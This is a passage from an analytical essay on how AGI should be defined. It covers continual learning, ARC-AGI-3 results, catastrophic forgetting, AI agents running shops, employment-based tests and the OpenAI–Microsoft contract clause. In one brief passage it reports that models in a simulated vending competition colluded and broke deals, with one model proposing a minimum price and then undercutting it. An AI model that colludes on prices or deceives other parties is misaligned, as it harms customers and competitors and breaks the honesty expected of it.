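| A fast learner that no employer adopts | Yes | No | No |

The definition says that none of them is AGI.

This seems right for the specialist if "general" is to mean anything. The specialist may also be the most realistic of the three. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence because it can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor. (A stronger internal model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, but the contrast holds.) He expects AI to become good at AI research early because, as in mathematics, a computer can check many of the results. One of these is how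 accurately a model predicts text it did not see in training.

But anyone relying on the definition for a warning would get none from the specialist, the system most likely to start an intelligence explosion. The definition is also ambiguous about whether a single model has to learn from failure or whether a series of models can meet the condition together. Suppose the specialist never changes after release, but its developer trains each successor on the failures of the previous version. Then only the series learns from failure.

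The fixed model is harder to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar system, a much more competent version of OpenAI's o3 that can acquire new skills only when its developer retrains it. They think it would arguably be AGI, since it could outperform people at a wide variety of tasks, although they expect it to fail badly at many real jobs. *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence* would rule it out. Given a new tax form, a human clerk would make a few mistakes and then get it right, while the model would repeat the same mistakes until its developer updated it.

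I would side with the definition if the question is what the machine can do. Frequent updates might hide the weakness from employers, but people would still have to notice it and arrange the training. For a government worried about unemployment, though, it hardly matters whether the model meets the definition, because the clerks would have lost their jobs even if it couldn't learn.

The third ruling looks wrong. A system that could learn any office job in a week would fail the definition if employers distrusted it or its developer kept it in the laboratory. It would then pass this condition once enough companies signed contracts, with no change to its software. The delay could be long. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and computing did.

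Sarma and colleagues avoid this result by defining AGI through performance at economically valuable work and treating deployment and the transformation of society as separate things to forecast. The three-condition definition could also avoid it by requiring feasibility rather than adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can be sure AI could do the work until firms have tried it in real workplaces. That is a good reason to want trials, but a few dozen convincing ones could provide the evidence long before most employers had adopted the system. The question of what should count as replacement would still need an answer, but the definition is more sensible if a machine's intelligence does not depend on how many employers have bought it.

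Even if the conditions are logically separate, one may cause another. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes automated AI research producing so much progress in one year that AI matches the best human experts in every field soon afterwards. If so, an AI specialised in AI research would not stay specialised for long. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, think AGI could arrive well before recursive self-improvement or well after it.

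The chance that all three conditions will be met depends heavily on how closely they are linked. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met by 2035, and the same developments would bring about all of them, the chance of AGI by then could be as high as 80%. If the conditions are statistically independent, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. It could be as low as 40% if meeting one condition made the others less likely.

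### Is the definition circular?

If self-improvement is part of the definition of AGI, "AGI would improve itself" is true by definition. It is then circular to argue that AI will improve itself because AGI is coming, since showing that AGI in this sense is coming already requires evidence that self-improving AI is coming.

The mistake is easy to miss because people also use AGI in weaker senses. Someone might accept Huang's declaration that AGI has arrived because of Astra's test scores, remember that AGI improves itself by definition, and conclude that an intelligence explosion has begun. But the scores supported at most a claim about AGI in a weaker sense.

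Two factual questions remain: whether a system that meets the conditions will exist, and how fast it would improve. The definition says nothing about speed. Chojecki at least gives a way to measure it, with a self-improvement coefficient:

κ = dC/dR

- C is the system's combined capability score, between 0 and 1.
- R is the total cost of the resources used so far, in a single unit such as dollars.
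- κ, the Greek letter kappa, is the extra capability gained for each extra unit of resources.

Suppose κ stays at 0.01 per million dollars and the system spends a million dollars a month. Its score then rises by 0.01 every month, which is linear growth. κ itself would have to increase for each dollar to buy more improvement than the last, and Chojecki measures that separately. His "Full AGI" must keep κ above a minimum published in advance, but he doesn't say what the minimum should be. The formula also counts improvements from any source, so it needs something like the comparison with an unmodified copy to show that the AI made them itself.

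Chojecki also proves that a "baby AGI", one level below Full AGI, will eventually become superintelligent if it improves fast enough. Even if the proof is sound, it does not show whether any real system will improve that fast.

A defender of the three-condition definition can reply that all definitions make some sentences trivially true. Aguilera Briones notes that definitions are not empirical hypotheses, so no experiment can refute them. He draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's idea of explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more precise one that suits a purpose. For example, physicists define a critical mass as the smallest amount of material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. That a critical mass sustains a chain reaction is then trivial, but how much uranium it takes depends on uranium's physical properties. Similarly, a definition of AGI could pick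 out a combination that matters, and whether anyone can build it would remain an empirical question.

There is a decent case that this combination matters. A system that met only one condition would still rely heavily on people to correct its mistakes, design its successor or do most of the world's work. One that met all three might need very little human help with any of these. The reply answers the charge of circularity, provided that nobody uses the definition as evidence for the prediction.

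Carnap also thought a good explication should be fruitful, and here the definition compares less favourably with critical mass. Physicists could explain why a chain reaction sustains itself above one particular mass, but nobody has shown that anything comparable happens when an AI meets the last of the three conditions. Self-improvement might be enough by itself to cause an intelligence explosion, and replacing human labour would be enough to cause mass unemployment.

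Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that people who predict such changes should stop talking about AGI and name the milestone they expect to cause each one. She suggests fully automated AI research for an intelligence explosion, and AI as adaptable as humans for massive and irrecoverable job losses. She also lists AI that could do without people because it no longer needs them to supply its energy or chips. She argues that AI abilities are so uneven that different definitions of AGI could be met at very different times. The three-condition definition would be met only when the last condition is, possibly years after the changes people wanted to use it to predict.

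## Learning from failure

People use the phrase "learning from failure" for at least four processes, and an AI system can do one of them well and another not at all. Whether a system meets the first of the three conditions depends on which process counts.

### Four kinds of learning

Suppose a company uses an AI agent (a model that can operate software as well as answer questions) to submit expense claims, and the finance department rejects one because it has no project code.

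The agent can retry within the same task. A language model works from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. That text now includes the rejection message, so the model adds the code and submits the claim again. Its weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how it responds, stay the same. When the session ends, the software clears the context, and the agent may make the same mistake in the next one.

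The agent can also keep notes between tasks. For example, it writes "claims need a project code" in a file, and the software adds the file to the context of the next session. This preserves only the part of the lesson that the agent put into words, and it helps only if the software finds the right note when the agent needs it.

A third possibility is to update the weights after deployment. A training program uses the record of failed and successful attempts to adjust the weights slightly, so that the successful action becomes more likely. The lesson then takes up no room in the context and can include things that are hard to describe. But everything else the model can do depends on the same weights, so the adjustment may damage unrelated skills.

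Finally, the developer can train its next model on past failures. Engineers collect examples of incomplete forms, or build practice software that rejects them, and months later the developer releases a new model without the fault, though the model that made the mistake never improves. If the rule is specific to one company, the developer may never hear of it.

| Kind of learning | What changes | What survives the session | State in late 2026 |
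|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying within a task | Text in the context window | Nothing | Strong, at least in games with fixed rules |
| Keeping notes | A file or database outside the model | Whatever the agent wrote down, if the software retrieves it | Small average gains, some losses |
| Updating the weights | The model itself | The whole adjustment, including any damage | Works in experiments, with trade-offs |
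| Training a successor | A later model | Whatever the developer noticed and trained on | Routine |

The requirement that a system learn from failure is most useful if it means continual learning, or lasting improvement from experience after training, in the system that failed. That learning could be stored in notes or weights. Retrying a task is not enough, because it leaves no lasting improvement. Training a successor is also a poor fit, since by that standard cars learn from failure when manufacturers study crashes and change the next design. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026) recommends testing for the ability itself, regardless of whether the system stores its experience in the context, in external memory or in the weights.

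### The argument that this is the missing ability

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of future AGI, defines AGI by the ability to learn from failure. To make today's AI better at a task, he argues, people have to gather data, build training environments or change the algorithms, and then produce a new AI. Getting an AI to drive a car takes dozens of experts several years, while a person learns in a few hours of practice, with a brain whose design has barely changed in 100,000 years. Byrnes reserves the term AGI for a single design that can learn as people do. Once somebody had built it, copies could teach themselves every job in the economy.

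Robots are his clearest example. A cheap robot can do the laundry and make coffee when a person operates it remotely, so it mainly lacks software.

One could object that a learner driver has already spent about seventeen years seeing, moving and watching traffic, and that a fair comparison would count those years as training. Byrnes can answer that nobody had to redesign the child during those years, since his test is whether engineers have to step in for each new job. A system that learned slowly but needed no engineers could therefore pass Byrnes's test but not meet Chollet's definition of intelligence, which is based on learning efficiency.

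Patel applied a similar argument to office work in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated their work five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what his audience liked, but rewriting a model's instructions never produced comparable improvement. He concluded that human workers are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and get better with practice, and less because of their raw intelligence.

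He compared using written instructions to teaching the saxophone through notes passed from one student to the next. A student tries once and makes a mistake. The teacher sends the student away, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next student, who has never touched a saxophone. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become.

Patel did see models learn during a session. When he wrote an essay with one, the model's first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote them it began to make good suggestions. It lost what it had learned when the session ended. Summarising the session helped only partly. The programming assistant Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement that had taken it and Patel a lot of work to find, because the summary left out the reason for it.

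He estimated that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He expected the effects to be enormous, because copies of a model working in different jobs could pool what they learned. In December 2025 he wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, though he has since shortened his forecasts.

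The December essay, which a forum reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also discusses the practice environments that AI companies were paying for to teach models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. The first claim is too strong. Even if every copy could learn Excel on the job, teaching the skill once before release might be cheaper than letting a million copies each make beginners' mistakes at a customer's expense.

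### The reply that substitutes will do

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on Patel's June essay that updating a model's weights could work much as human learning does. A person notices that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague mentions it, and adjusts. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful actions more likely, follows the same pattern. Greenblatt thought current AI was worse at this because it judged its own work less reliably and learned less from each attempt. He considered both gaps to be differences of degree that were shrinking.

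He also thought that simple retraining, with a little reinforcement learning, would probably solve Patel's own podcast problems, and that nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use product. He believed that something other than an inability to learn on the job was holding AI back on most useful tasks. He expected AI research to be fully automated before AI could learn from experience as efficiently as the best people.

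Another commenter helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. In it, developers retrain their models on new data every week and eventually every day, including more and more data from real jobs. Within months, better methods replace this retraining. The commenter estimated a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job as humans do by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, largely because he expected AI systems that write code to speed up the research.

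As the interval between models shrinks, training a successor becomes hard to distinguish from updating the weights. If an agent makes a mistake on Monday but no longer makes it on Tuesday, its employer may not care which happened. But the update has to include that employer's own corrections. Customers' preferences will sometimes conflict if they all share one set of weights, and somebody has to pay to train and run a separate set for each customer if they don't.

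Notes and long contexts avoid that drawback. They should work best where people can write down most of what matters, which is why Patel exempted programming from his doubts. His saxophone example is persuasive for physical skills but much less so for expense claims. Much office work is somewhere in between, so experiments are needed to find out how well these substitutes work.

### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

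Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a system works out something unfamiliar. It consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules, including what counts as winning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers excluded words, numbers and cultural symbols, and tried to avoid resembling existing games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered using it only if at least two of them finished every level.

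A player's score on a level compares its number of moves with that of a typical successful person:

score = (h / a)²

- h is the number of moves the person needed.
- a is the number of moves the AI needed.

The AI's score is the square of the ratio of human moves to AI moves, which penalises trial and error heavily. If a person needs 10 moves, an AI that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones because they combine what the player should have learned before. Thinking time between moves doesn't affect the score.

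Scores on the semi-private set, 55 games that the public cannot see, rose quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, reasoning kept between requests | 99.9% |

In the standard set-up, Astra kept only the notes it wrote, and the software discarded the rest of its reasoning after each move. The other set-up kept Astra's reasoning and, when the record grew too long, replaced it with a summary.

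OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described this problem in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappeared too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries, the score on the easier public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

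### What the gap in Astra's scores shows

The two headline figures slightly exaggerate the gap, because Astra got them at different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 98.6% with its reasoning preserved. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. Astra therefore did worse in the standard set-up mostly because it lost its earlier thinking, not because it couldn't understand the games.

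Astra's weights were the same in both set-ups and did not change during play, so the gap shows how much Astra depends on memory within a single game. It does not show that Astra improves from one game to the next, because its notes lasted only for one game. In the expense claims example, a near-perfect score is good evidence that an agent would sort out the project code, but no evidence that it would remember the code the next day.

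The result is still remarkable for what it shows about retrying. ARC Prize found that Astra, with its reasoning kept, used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. But Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid people roughly $18 for each game they attempted and finished.

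OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which set-up is fair. ARC Prize told The Decoder that it uses one standard arrangement, without any company's special settings, to compare models fairly. It also thinks a future AGI should manage with its own notes. OpenAI replies that it used the same settings as its products. The higher score is more relevant for judging what an employer could get from Astra, because human employees also remember their reasoning from one action to the next.

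ARC Prize has good reason to be wary of special software. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a program that researchers had built around a few of the public games. In another, it scored 0% with or without the program. The researchers had done the learning, and what they learned did not transfer to the second game. This objection does not apply to the settings that preserved Astra's reasoning, because they contained no advice about the games. A developer could also raise scores by training a model on thousands of similar games. Keeping the test games private makes this harder but does not rule it out.

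When ARC Prize launched the test, it warned that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated the warning for Astra. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result. A new employee, by contrast, has to deal with customers who change their minds and managers who disagree about what counts as success.

### When new learning overwrites old

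Updating a model's weights can make it lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In the usual experiment, researchers train a model on task A, then on B, then on C, and check whether it can still do A. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that learning something new changes the weights that held the old knowledge. Researchers first saw such forgetting in tiny models more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large ones. People forget too, but usually gradually.

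A useful measure is backward transfer, the change in a model's score on a task between when it finishes learning that task and when it finishes learning the full sequence of tasks. If a model scores 80% on task A after learning it and 50% after also learning tasks B and C, its backward transfer for A is −30 percentage points.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), from researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere, compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then answer financial questions, then answer biology questions. A method that only rewrites the model's instructions improved its financial results by almost 40%, then lost nearly all that gain during the biology stage, so learning can be overwritten in written instructions as well as in weights. The most stable method trained the model to stay close to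 its own earlier answers. With it, the model finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects, so severe forgetting is not inevitable.

The same caution became a weakness when the facts changed. The researchers took four snapshots of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026, and trained the model on facts that had changed between them. With the method that had been most stable, the model struggled to learn the new facts, and its score on unchanged facts also fell, from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning was best at updating facts without harming the others, but it did badly at predicting share prices from company reports, where feedback is noisy and an apparent success may be luck. All these results come from one small model without extended reasoning, so larger models may behave differently.

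Improving a model's written instructions as well as its weights can help. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning alone answered 16.4% of a set of hard questions correctly. Improving the instructions afterwards raised the score to 19.3%, and alternating between improving instructions and weights during training raised it to 21.2%. Giving the jointly trained model instructions optimised for the original model lowered its score to 17.9%. If a company updates its agent's weights, the agent's old notes may therefore no longer suit it.

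Larger models have had modest success with notes. In *AgentStream*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 a series of 300 tasks, 50 from each of six benchmarks, in areas including programming, web research and customer service. They tried five ways of saving lessons, such as a growing list of strategies or a searchable store of memories. Nobody told the agents whether their answers were right, so the agents had to judge for themselves, as they often would at work.

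Saved lessons raised the average score by 1.4 percentage points over the same model without them when the agent kept separate notes for each benchmark, and by less than one point when it carried notes from one benchmark to another. Gemini gained 2.4 points on average and Claude 1.2, while GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with notes. The best single result took Gemini from 56.6% to 62.0%. Putting every lesson into the instructions worked well for one kind of task but hurt performance when the tasks were mixed, presumably because advice about one kind interfered with another.

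Yan and colleagues suggest that notes did not help GPT-5.4 because it solved the fewest tasks to begin with. A model that mostly fails has notes mostly about failures, and it cannot reliably tell from them what would have worked. If they are right, these agents learned mainly from success, and learning from failure, which the condition emphasises, is harder. Newer models may do better, since Astra's precise note-keeping contributed a lot to its result on ARC-AGI-3.

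### Agents that run a business

Running a business gives an agent months of related decisions and many mistakes to learn from. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, dealing with suppliers, late deliveries and refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. In a version where models compete and can email one another, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon charged less.

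These models can evidently keep a simple business going for a simulated year. But the final balance does not distinguish what a model learned from the skill it started with. An agent that sets good prices in January and never changes them could finish with more money than one that begins badly and improves every month.

AI agents have done worse at running real shops. In April 2026 Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, put a Gemini agent called Mona in charge of a Stockholm café, with a budget of $21,000 and human baristas. Mona arranged electricity, permits and job advertisements. About four weeks later, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Some of that spending was on opening the café, but Mona had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish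 on the menu used. A member of Andon's staff thought the limited context window was the cause, because Mona "completely forgets" an old order once it falls outside that window.

Luna, an agent that manages a shop in San Francisco, had a similar lapse. It dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) notes that the shop was still losing money in September.

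In Andon's newest test, three stronger models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all fifteen had lost money after 77 hours. Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. The result is weak evidence about learning, because few businesses run by people make a profit in their first three days, and an agent with no customers gets little feedback.

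The café and the shop are more informative, but their failures may be easier to fix than they look. Ordinary stock-control software remembers every order, and an agent that checked it would not need to be more intelligent to stop buying gloves. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, doubts that better surrounding software would be enough. In January 2026 she wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. She thought this explained why they did worse on long, open-ended projects while beating experts at single tasks. Researchers could test her explanation directly by running two copies of the same shop for six months, erasing one agent's notes every night, and comparing the shops' profits.

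## Replacing human workers as a test

A shop owner comparing those two agents would look at the profits and not need to know how either agent's memory works. Under economic substitution tests, a system likewise counts as AGI when it can do, or does, the work that people do for pay, regardless of how it works internally.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson proposed his employment test in a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He meant it literally, as an extract published by the Foresight Institute shows. He sampled 22 occupations from a national list of vacancies, including paralegal, computer programmer, roofer's helper, dishwasher and marriage counsellor. At least eight are mainly manual, so no program confined to a computer could do them all.

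Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the fraction of such jobs that machines could perform acceptably, without a threshold for passing. "Acceptably" is a fairly modest standard, since a machine paralegal would have to be good enough for the firm to keep but wouldn't have to be better than the people it replaced.

Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", because humans do all of them, though no single human does. MIRI, which leaned towards Nilsson's test after comparing it with several others, suggested setting a vocational exam for every job on an agreed list. It admitted that this was a bit unfair, since probably nobody could pass them all. But it argued that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of the exams given a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI could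 train much faster. On this view, the exams indirectly test how well a system learns.

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes Nilsson's claim that human-level AI would "necessarily imply" that machines could do most paid tasks. But machines could do most paid tasks without human-level AI, and this gap in Nilsson's reasoning matters for every later version of the test. Thousands of separate programs, each built for one job, could do the work without any of them having general ability.

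Nilsson instead preferred "educable" systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. Adams and colleagues, who included Goertzel and Bach, turned this into a requirement that the system should not need reprogramming for a new task. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, would not have met this requirement, because moving it to insurance or call-centre work would have taken significant reprogramming. The employment test therefore tests general intelligence only if it includes a condition about how the system came to do the jobs.

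The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) objects to the goal of replacing workers. He warns that machines built to replace people, instead of making them more productive, could concentrate wealth and power until everyone else has no way to improve their position. He calls this the Turing Trap. His warning does not show that the test is inaccurate, but the test leaves out the value of making workers more productive. A program that let every nurse care for twice as many patients would be very valuable, yet it would score nothing if it could not do a nurse's job alone.

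### What OpenAI's charter requires

OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by the work it can do, but almost every term differs from Nilsson's. AGI must "outperform" people, whereas Nilsson required only acceptable performance. It must do so at "most economically valuable work", which sets a rough pass mark, and it must be "highly autonomous", which excludes tools that need constant direction.

The charter does not specify which people the systems must outperform, or whether a machine outperforms a person if its work is slightly worse but costs a hundredth as much. "Most" presumably means more than half, but that could be measured in hours, tasks, jobs or wages. Physical work is economically valuable, so on a plain reading it counts.

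People often misremember the definition in ways that make it easier to satisfy. Fortune described it as a system that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as or better than a human. Adding *cognitive* leaves out building, cleaning and nursing, and adding *as well as* lets a system qualify by matching people rather than outperforming them.

A machine could also outperform people without replacing them. The Foresight Institute cites the law of comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can check 100 insurance claims or write 20 letters, while a person can check 10 claims or write 10 letters. Writing a letter takes the machine as long as checking five claims, but it takes the person only as long as checking one. As long as machine time is scarce, it makes sense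 to leave the letters to people.

However, the person's wage could be very low if machine time is cheap. The person's ten letters save half an hour of machine time, so if machine time costs $1 an hour, nobody has a reason to pay the person more than 50 cents an hour. The economist Robin Hanson, whom the Foresight Institute quotes, describes a future in which machines do almost all jobs for less than a human needs to live on. The charter's definition could therefore be met while most people still had jobs or after most had lost them, depending on the price and supply of computing power.

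### Every task and every occupation

Researchers who survey AI experts have tried to be more exact by asking about two conditions. In Aguilera Briones's summary, "high-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" applies the same standard to every occupation.

Both conditions replace the charter's "most" with "every", and both include cost. "Unaided" rules out a machine that needs a person to check its work. The organisers also told respondents to ignore aspects of work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They asked respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, so full automation of labour, as defined, does not require anyone to lose a job.

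The experts' median dates for the two conditions were 69 years apart, even though a machine that can do every task in an occupation can do the occupation. Their answers were therefore inconsistent despite the precise wording. Perhaps "task" made them think of short, well-defined pieces of work, while "occupation" reminded them of everything else that people do in their jobs.

Both conditions require more than ordinary human-level ability. A machine that met them would be better at surgery than surgeons and better at plumbing than plumbers, and would cost less to hire, which is much closer to superintelligence.

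### Eight results from one economy

In a hypothetical economy with 100 hours of paid work, people traditionally do 35 hours at a computer and 65 in places such as kitchens, hospitals and building sites. AI could do 28 of the computer hours well and cheaply, and employers have handed over 10. AI can therefore do 80% of computer work and 28% of all work, but it has taken over only 10% of all work.

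The table applies eight tests to this economy. For simplicity, it treats cognitive, digital and non-physical work as the same 35 hours. One test comes from Elon Musk. A second Huxiu essay reports that he predicted in September 2026 that AI would be able to do all digital work independently by the end of 2027.

| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | A rising fraction of jobs that AI can do acceptably | No pass mark; the fraction depends on how the hours make up jobs |
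| OpenAI's charter, read plainly | Outperform people at most paid work | Fail: 28% at best |
| Fortune's version of the charter | Match people at most cognitive tasks | Pass: 80% |
| METR's definition | Automate the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level | Arguable pass on feasibility (80%); fail on adoption (29%) |
| Musk's standard | Do all digital work | Fail: 7 hours remain |
| High-level machine intelligence | Do every task better and more cheaply | Fail |
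| Full automation of labour | Do every occupation better and more cheaply | Fail |
| Replacement in the three-condition definition | Replace workers at scale | 10% replaced, but no threshold |

Two people could agree on all four numbers and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. The economy meets the definition in Fortune's version of the charter but not the one in the original, though the two differ by only a few words.

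Counting wages instead of hours could reverse the charter's result. If every hour of work paid the same, AI could do 28% of the work by value. If an hour at a computer paid twice as much as any other hour, the figure would be about 41%. It would pass half if computer work paid a little over three times as much. The same software could therefore count as AGI in an economy with very unequal pay but not in a more equal one.

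The result of Nilsson's test depends on how employers divide work into jobs. Suppose seven people do the 35 computer hours, five hours each, and each person's job includes one hour that AI cannot do. AI can then do 28 of the hours, or 80% of the work, but none of the seven jobs in full. The employer could still give those 28 hours to AI and the other seven hours to two people, which would put five people out of work.

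### The moving basket

When machines take over work, people usually find other work, so the total that "most" is measured against keeps changing. According to the US Department of Agriculture, farming employed 41% of the American workforce in 1900, 4% in 1970 and 1.9% in 2000.

Suppose we fix the basket of jobs as it was in 1900, and machines can now do 95% of that year's farm work. They score 39% from farming alone, before anyone counts washing machines or automatic telephone exchanges. If the basket instead contains the jobs of 2000, all of farming makes up 1.9% of it, so even perfect farm machinery would score less than 2%. (The fall in employment is only a rough guide to what machines did, because fertiliser and better seed also raised output per worker.)

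Machines probably passed the halfway mark long ago if the basket dates from 1800. ParrotRobot (2025), an engineer who builds AI systems, points out in *ParrotRobot's Shortform* that this makes the charter's definition sound absurd. More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, but nobody would say that farm machines outperform humans at most economically valuable work. ParrotRobot would therefore require AI to do more than half of all valuable work even after the economy has adjusted. AI would then earn more than half of national income, and wages would make up much less than half.

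Another user of the forum preferred to measure by today's values. Suppose someone in 1800 could telephone 2025 and judge the importance of mechanised farming by asking what share of the economy it made up. The share would be tiny, as it would be for top hats. Spending on top hats is low because people stopped wanting them, but spending on food production is low because machines made food cheap. An AI that did all office work for almost nothing could fail ParrotRobot's test for the same reason, as long as people still paid humans for manual work.

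ParrotRobot replied that people in such a world would not say AGI had arrived, because AI still could not do most of their work. With a fixed basket, fifty years of ordinary software development could count as AGI.

A deadline would remove most of that second problem. Farming's share of the American workforce took 70 years to fall from 41% to 4%. If AI could do half of the work people do in 2026 by 2031, the change would be too fast to mistake for ordinary growth. A basket of jobs fixed for a few years is also practical, because testers know in advance which jobs it contains.

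Over longer periods, the important question is whether AI can also learn the jobs that people move into. Farm workers replaced by combine harvesters found other employment partly because the harvesters could not learn those jobs too. Horses could do little else, so they did not find other work when engines replaced them. Researchers could follow people who lose work to AI and record how long it takes before AI can do their next jobs. If that time fell from decades to months, workers would have almost no other jobs to move into, and the AI would have shown the educability that Nilsson wanted.

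### The test in a contract

The charter's vagueness had legal consequences because OpenAI and Microsoft used nearly the same definition in their 2019 contract, which became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The charter refers to "systems", so a thousand specialised programs might together satisfy it, but the contract required a single system that outperformed humans at most of this work.

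VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI. OpenAI therefore controlled a decision from which it stood to gain. A dispute was almost inevitable, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, because the agreement was so opaque and so much money depended on it.

Accounts differ on whether the $100 billion profit threshold in the undisclosed 2023 agreement is the whole test. In the passage from The Information that Willison reproduces, it is, and OpenAI's systems need only have "the ability to generate" the profits. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the threshold as an addition to the old requirement that the systems outperform people at work.

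The main advantage of a profit test is that accountants can check the profits a company has made. The word "ability" weakens this advantage, because someone has to estimate what a system could earn. If the threshold referred to actual profits, Microsoft had little reason to worry that OpenAI would reach it soon, because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

Under the terms that OpenAI announced in October 2025, if the expert panel had verified a declaration of AGI, Microsoft would have lost its share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive rights, and its access to the confidential methods used to develop OpenAI's models. That access would otherwise have continued until 2030. But Microsoft would have kept its licence to the models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI, so a declaration was already worth less to OpenAI than before.

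The panel dealt with Microsoft's fear of a premature declaration but did not make the definition of AGI any clearer. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that nobody outside knew how the panel would work or what definition it would use. Another part of the deal set limits on computing power, which engineers can measure. The limits would apply to Microsoft's models if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before a declaration.

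In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft jointly stated that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved, remained the same. Two months later they announced terms based on dates. According to Microsoft, its licence to the models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap. The announcement does not mention AGI, the panel or the confidential research methods. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, citing the promise that payments will not depend on technological progress.

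*OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that Altman's new principles for OpenAI also place less emphasis on a future AGI, and more on the present, than the company's 2018 charter did.

Companies often prefer a fixed date to a condition they might have to argue about in court, so abandoning the clause does not prove that the definition is meaningless. But in seven years, with good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, the two companies never published a procedure for deciding whether a system met the definition.

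### Removing the people, or removing the AI

Forecasters cannot solve the problem with a fixed date, because the date is what they are trying to predict. Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, suggests comparing how output in one sector of the economy would change if all the people suddenly disappeared with how it would change if all the AI disappeared instead. These effects define three thresholds.

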